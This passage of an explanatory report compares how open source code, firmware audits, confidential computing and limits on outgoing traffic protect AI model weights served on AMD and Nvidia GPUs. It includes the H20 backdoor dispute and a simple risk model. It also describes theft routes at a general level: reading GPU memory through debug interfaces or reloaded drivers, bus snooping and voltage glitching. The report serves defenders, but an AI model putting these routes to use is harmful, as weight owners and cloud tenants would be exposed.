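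Reviews vary in depth. *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, one of the approved reviewers, describes three scopes. The narrowest covers attacks from outside the chip, such as over the PCIe bus. The next adds attacks from one component inside the device on another, and the widest adds physical tampering. A weight owner would want at least the middle scope, because it would cover attacks such as a compromised video engine attacking the PSP.

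*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that firmware doesn't pass or fail a review, so a published report doesn't certify that the firmware is safe. Reviewers publish nothing unless the vendor asks them to, and the vendor can leave out flaws that need more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. But reviewers can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld information they needed. The Open Compute Project has since added minimum security requirements, called S.O.L.I.D., which vendors declare that they meet and reviewers check.

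NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in a paid review of Caliptra, an open-source security processor design for data-centre chips, and the developers fixed them before the report came out. The review was still needed even though Caliptra's source was already public.

*OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes AMD as one of the first companies "to prototype publishing a short-form audit", in this case for the MI300X GPU. When the Open Compute Project launched OCP-SAFE, it named AMD, SK Hynix and Intel as participants. It is unclear whether Nvidia has had GPU firmware reviewed since.

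The MI300X review is probably weak evidence about a server running today. The blog post dates from October 2023, two months before AMD launched the GPU, and AMD has since fixed several flaws in MI300X firmware. Any hash from that review would belong to an early version. The framework calls for a review of every production release and lets customers request one. A company that plans to run gigawatts of Instinct GPUs should be able to get AMD to act on such a request.

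## Which attacks on served weights source code helps against

Published source code can help people find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, or find a back door that is already in a release. It can also shorten the time that a known flaw stays open, because an operator who can compile the driver doesn't have to wait for the vendor's fix. How much this helps a weight owner depends mostly on who is trying to steal the weights.

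| Attacker | Layer attacked | What source does on AMD | What source does on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program or tenant on the same machine | Kernel or virtualization driver, firmware | Can prevent or shorten attacks on the drivers | Can prevent or shorten attacks on the kernel modules |
| An intruder with administrator rights on the host | None in particular, since no flaw is needed | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, until confidential computing is on |
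| An insider at the vendor | Probably the code that outsiders can't read | Can reveal a back door anywhere above the firmware | Can reveal a back door in the kernel modules, but not in CUDA |
| A thief of the signing key | Firmware | Nothing | Nothing, though attestation may reveal the attack |
| Someone with physical access | Buses, memory chips, the start-up process | Nothing | Nothing |

### A program or tenant on the same machine

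Someone who rents part of a server starts with no access to another customer's weights. To reach the 117-megabyte block from the earlier example, they must exploit a flaw in whatever separates the two customers.

Source code helps most against this attacker. Outsiders have found serious flaws in both vendors' open drivers, and operators can compile the fixes themselves. This takes longer with Nvidia, which releases its source as snapshots of whole versions.

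Source helps much less below the driver, with flaws such as the poor isolation of AMD's JPEG engines.

A neighbour can also bypass the driver. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who reach GPU memory over a badly divided network, or from another tenant's GPU on the same NVLink connection. A badly divided network is usually a configuration mistake at one data centre, so an auditor won't find it in source code.

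### An administrator needs no driver flaw

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password and becomes root on a server without confidential computing. The intruder can then read the weights in several ways:

- While the model loads, they can read the serving program's memory through Linux's ordinary debugging interface.
- Once the weights are on the GPU, they can add code to the serving process that asks ROCm or CUDA to copy the block back to host memory.
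- On AMD, they can read GPU memory through the amdgpu_vram debugging file. If the operator has removed that file, they can usually load a driver that still has it.
- On Nvidia, they can change the open kernel module and reload it, much as Yan and colleagues did for their research.

All of these attacks use features that work as intended, so removing every bug from amdkfd would not stop the intruder from getting the weights.

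Jain and colleagues cite an attack called TunnelS, in which the attacker runs no code on the victim's host. Another host that takes no part in serving uses a modified driver to copy GPU memory out while the PCIe bus is idle, and inference carries on as usual.

Confidential computing closes most of these routes. In the configuration Nvidia validates, the GPU driver runs only inside the protected virtual machine, and the host has no Nvidia driver. Nvidia calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers, and its reference design is meant to let AI companies put their weights on customers' machines.

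An intruder on the host then needs a flaw in the protected machine or in the hardware around it, so auditing the open kernel modules becomes worth the effort. The owner also has to prevent anyone from logging in to the protected machine as an administrator, because that access would make the easy attacks possible again.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, explains that the protection on Nvidia's H100 also relies on a trusted Intel or AMD CPU. With an AMD CPU, the owner of weights on an Nvidia GPU has to trust AMD's PSP firmware too.

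*Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) described Nvidia's confidential computing as the only kind for GPUs that was arriving on a large scale. AMD has since advertised similar features for the MI350P but has given few details. An owner is therefore probably safer from a dishonest cloud provider on Nvidia's partly closed stack with confidential computing than on AMD's open stack without it.

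### An insider at the vendor

A dishonest engineer at AMD or Nvidia can put a back door into code that customers install willingly. The obvious place to hide it at AMD is the firmware, while an engineer at Nvidia could also hide it in the CUDA driver library, cuBLAS or the ptxas compiler.

An AMD engineer who wanted to hide a back door in amdkfd would have to post the change on a public mailing list, and it would stay in the kernel's commit history under their name. This is a deterrent, but insiders have hidden back doors in open-source projects before.

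In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, an open-source compression package, hid a back door in its test files and release archives. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because logins on his machine had become about half a second slower. The public source code didn't prevent the attack, but after Freund reported it, the code helped others quickly find out which versions were affected and how the back door worked.

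### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The insider could also be the whole company, acting willingly or under pressure from a government. China raised this possibility in 2025 about the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The alleged functions were location tracking and remote shutdown, but the same closed code could also hide a function that steals weights.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 and to hand over relevant materials, Fortune (2025) reported. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that tracking and shutdown technologies were mature, and noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. The summons came about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China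 summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Nvidia denied the claim at once and published a longer denial in English and Chinese within days. In the longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a secret control would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia writes that secure products need internal testing and "independent validation", but it names no validator and offers no source code or firmware for inspection. The denial may well be true, but customers had to trust Nvidia that it was.

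China could have proved its claim with one demonstration, such as a message that makes an H20 shut down, but it doesn't appear to have published one. Nvidia's denial was harder to prove, because no single test can show that a chip has no hidden function.

Nvidia could still have made the claim much less plausible. A GPU like the H20 normally reaches the internet through its host, so reviewers could have recorded all of a test server's traffic and looked for anything unexplained. This would catch a GPU that reports its location every day, but not one that waits for a secret signal. To rule that out in software, reviewers would need the source code of the GSP firmware, the CUDA libraries and the start-up code, and would have to compile it themselves and match the result to the binaries on real H20s. Even then, somebody could have built the function into the circuits. To check for that, reviewers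 would need the chip's design files and would have to examine finished chips to see whether they match the design.

AMD could have offered somewhat more in the same position. It could have pointed to the public source code of its runtime and libraries, which Chinese engineers could have compiled and searched for code that contacts an outside server. Nvidia could do this only for its kernel modules and a few libraries. AMD could also have mentioned the outside review of the MI300X. But a shutdown command would most naturally be in firmware or hardware, and AMD's GPU firmware is as closed as Nvidia's.

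A confidential review of the kind the Open Compute Project arranges would have been the most practical evidence either company could offer, particularly if both sides had accepted the reviewers and the company had published a hash of the firmware. It might not have ended the dispute, because China also had commercial and political reasons to discourage purchases of American chips.

### A thief of the signing key

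An intruder who steals AMD's or Nvidia's firmware signing key could sign a malicious file that the GPU would run, but they would still have to get it onto the GPU. They could take over the host and replace the firmware file on its disk, or slip the malicious file into the vendor's updates.

An audit can't prevent a thief from installing modified firmware, because the auditors read the genuine version. Published firmware source would even save the thief some work, since they could add a few lines and compile the result instead of altering a binary.

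The owner needs a way to detect the wrong binary. On an H100, attestation should reveal it, unless the thief can also forge Nvidia's reference values or make the firmware report false measurements. On an MI300X, an operator can compare the files on disk with those in linux-firmware, but someone who rents the GPU remotely doesn't appear to have an equivalent check.

If AMD published the firmware source with a reproducible build, outsiders could also show that a suspicious binary didn't come from that source. This would help reveal the attack only after someone had obtained the binary and become suspicious of it.

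### Someone with physical access

A technician with the right equipment can bypass the software. Jain and colleagues cite the Hermes attack, in which researchers rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording PCIe bus traffic. Confidential computing encrypts this traffic, so the attacker has to attack the memory or the processor instead.

It isn't clear how well Nvidia's GPU memory resists attack, because published accounts disagree about whether the newer GPUs encrypt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory but the newer B100 does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues, however, write that both generations keep the weights in memory as plaintext, behind access controls. The kernel modules' source code is unlikely to settle the question,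 because it concerns hardware. Nvidia could settle it by publishing the specification, and a well-equipped laboratory could do so by probing a chip.

Attackers can also interfere with the check on firmware. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* shows that briefly disturbing the supply voltage of AMD server CPUs lets attackers run their own code on the PSP without AMD's key. This attack doesn't require finding a programming mistake, so source code is little help in preventing it.

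### A simple model of the total risk

Suppose a breach of any one layer exposes the weights, and that breaches of different layers are independent. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − driver risk) × (1 − user-space risk) × (1 − firmware risk)

Take a 10 percent risk for the kernel driver over some period, and 5 percent each for user space and firmware. The chance that all three hold is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.2 percent, so the total risk is 18.8 percent. Now suppose that an audit halves the risk of any layer whose source outsiders can read:

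| Layers with published source | Driver | User space | Firmware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 5% | 18.8% |
| Driver (roughly Nvidia) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Driver and user space (roughly AMD) | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 12.0% |
| All three | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Even perfect drivers and libraries would not bring the total below the 5 percent that comes from firmware.

All these figures are invented. Halving may overstate the benefit, since Anderson's argument implies that publication can help attackers as much as auditors.

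It is also doubtful that the layers fail independently, because one intruder on a vendor's build machines could alter the driver, the libraries and the firmware together. In the extreme case, the other layers fail only when the driver also fails. The total then starts at 10 percent and falls to 5 percent when outsiders audit the driver, and auditing user space as well doesn't lower it further. AMD's advantage in the table depends on the layers failing separately.

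The model also leaves out the administrator, who doesn't need to breach any layer. Adding a 20 percent risk that someone steals an administrator's password raises the total with no published source from 18.8 to 35.0 percent. Auditing both the driver and user space lowers it only to 29.6 percent. If confidential computing removed the administrator's access completely, the total would fall back to 18.8 percent without any code audit.

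### What security guidance asks of accelerators

The main published guidance for AI developers asks for isolation and attestation more than for source code.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The list includes flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate compromise of its supply chain, back doors in access controls, and bribery. SecurityWeek reports that RAND called for completely isolated networks and for hardware that decrypts weights for inference but never lets the decrypted weights leave. RAND also called for audited code. An owner could presumably meet that recommendation by reading the source under a confidentiality agreement, so the vendor wouldn't have to publish it.

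The most detailed requirements for accelerators are in a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose name refers to the highest of RAND's five security levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for state operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to a billion dollars. They tell AI developers to write these features into their contracts for accelerators:

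- a built-in identity and protected storage for keys
- memory that the accelerator itself can close to the host
- encrypted links between accelerators
- checks on all code before it runs
- attestation
- protection against physical tampering

The list doesn't include published source code. The draft also requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which rules out firmware modified and signed by the owner. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are useful, but properly signed firmware containing an insider's back door would pass all of them.

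Source code does matter for two of the draft's other measures. Thiergart and colleagues recommend custom development for critical components whose suppliers pose an unacceptable risk, with the developer keeping the source code, build scripts and tests. An AI company could start from AMD's published code for everything above the firmware, but on Nvidia GPUs it would have to replace much of CUDA.

The other measure concerns composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines several permitted GPU operations that together leak the weights. One proposed defence is to merge the model's operations into a few larger GPU programs and verify that these can't leak anything. On AMD, a reviewer can follow such a program through an open compiler to the machine code. On Nvidia, the closed-source ptxas does the last step of compilation, so the reviewer has to trust it or disassemble the result.

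AI developers have made similar requests. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* asks for GPUs that can prove their identity and integrity, and for weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. Eclypsium's *Securing AI Data Centers* (2025), a security vendor's brochure, lists OpenAI's other requests, including isolation between tenants, physical security and audit programmes designed for AI. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs goes further on software by preferring reproducible builds.

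The US government's standards body, NIST, is still writing its guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft, covers the computing environment and leaves the supply chain and personnel to separate work. Attacks by an insider at the vendor or by someone who steals its signing key would mostly fall under that separate work. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft may influence federal purchasing rules. Those rules could eventually let the government demand firmware reviews from GPU vendors, if NIST decides to ask for them.

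### Dedicated machines and limits on outgoing traffic

An audit helps only with flaws that the auditors find. Some other measures limit the damage from unknown flaws, including those in closed firmware.

Running a model on dedicated machines keeps other tenants off them. The JPEG flaws and LeftoverLocals then matter much less, because an attacker first has to get a program onto the machine. The owner should also avoid sharing GPU links and management networks with other tenants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a breach of the systems that manage servers and their firmware can spread across a whole cluster.

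Limits on outgoing traffic work against more attackers, because most of them have to send the weights somewhere. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send in under three minutes at 6 gigabytes a second.

A server needs only about 200 kilobytes a second to send text to 1,000 users at 200 characters a second each. If separate network hardware enforced that limit, the same theft would take 58 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. The limit would hold whether the thief had used a flaw in amdkfd, a back door in cuBLAS or a stolen signing key.

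In the risk model, a limit that stopped half of all thefts would cut the total risk from 18.8 to 9.4 percent. Publishing and auditing everything above the firmware would cut it to 12.0 percent, and doing both would cut it to 6.0 percent. One half is another invented figure. However, the limit would also reduce the risk from firmware, which auditing the open layers can't do.

The limit gets weaker as the service grows. A million users at the same speed would need 200 megabytes a second, so a thief who controlled all the servers could send out a terabyte in 83 minutes. The operator therefore needs a limit for each server and an alarm that goes off when many servers send unusual data at once. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. They designed it for networks with no outside connections, where a developer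 uses a model for its own research. According to SecurityWeek, RAND considered it "currently not feasible" to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers.

A serving machine also needs some connections besides the one to its users. NVIDIA's configuration lets the protected machine contact only a few approved services, such as those that supply keys and software images. Source code can help an operator write such rules. An operator who has read RCCL's source knows which connections it should open between servers and can block the rest. With a closed library, the operator has to watch its traffic and guess which connections it needs.
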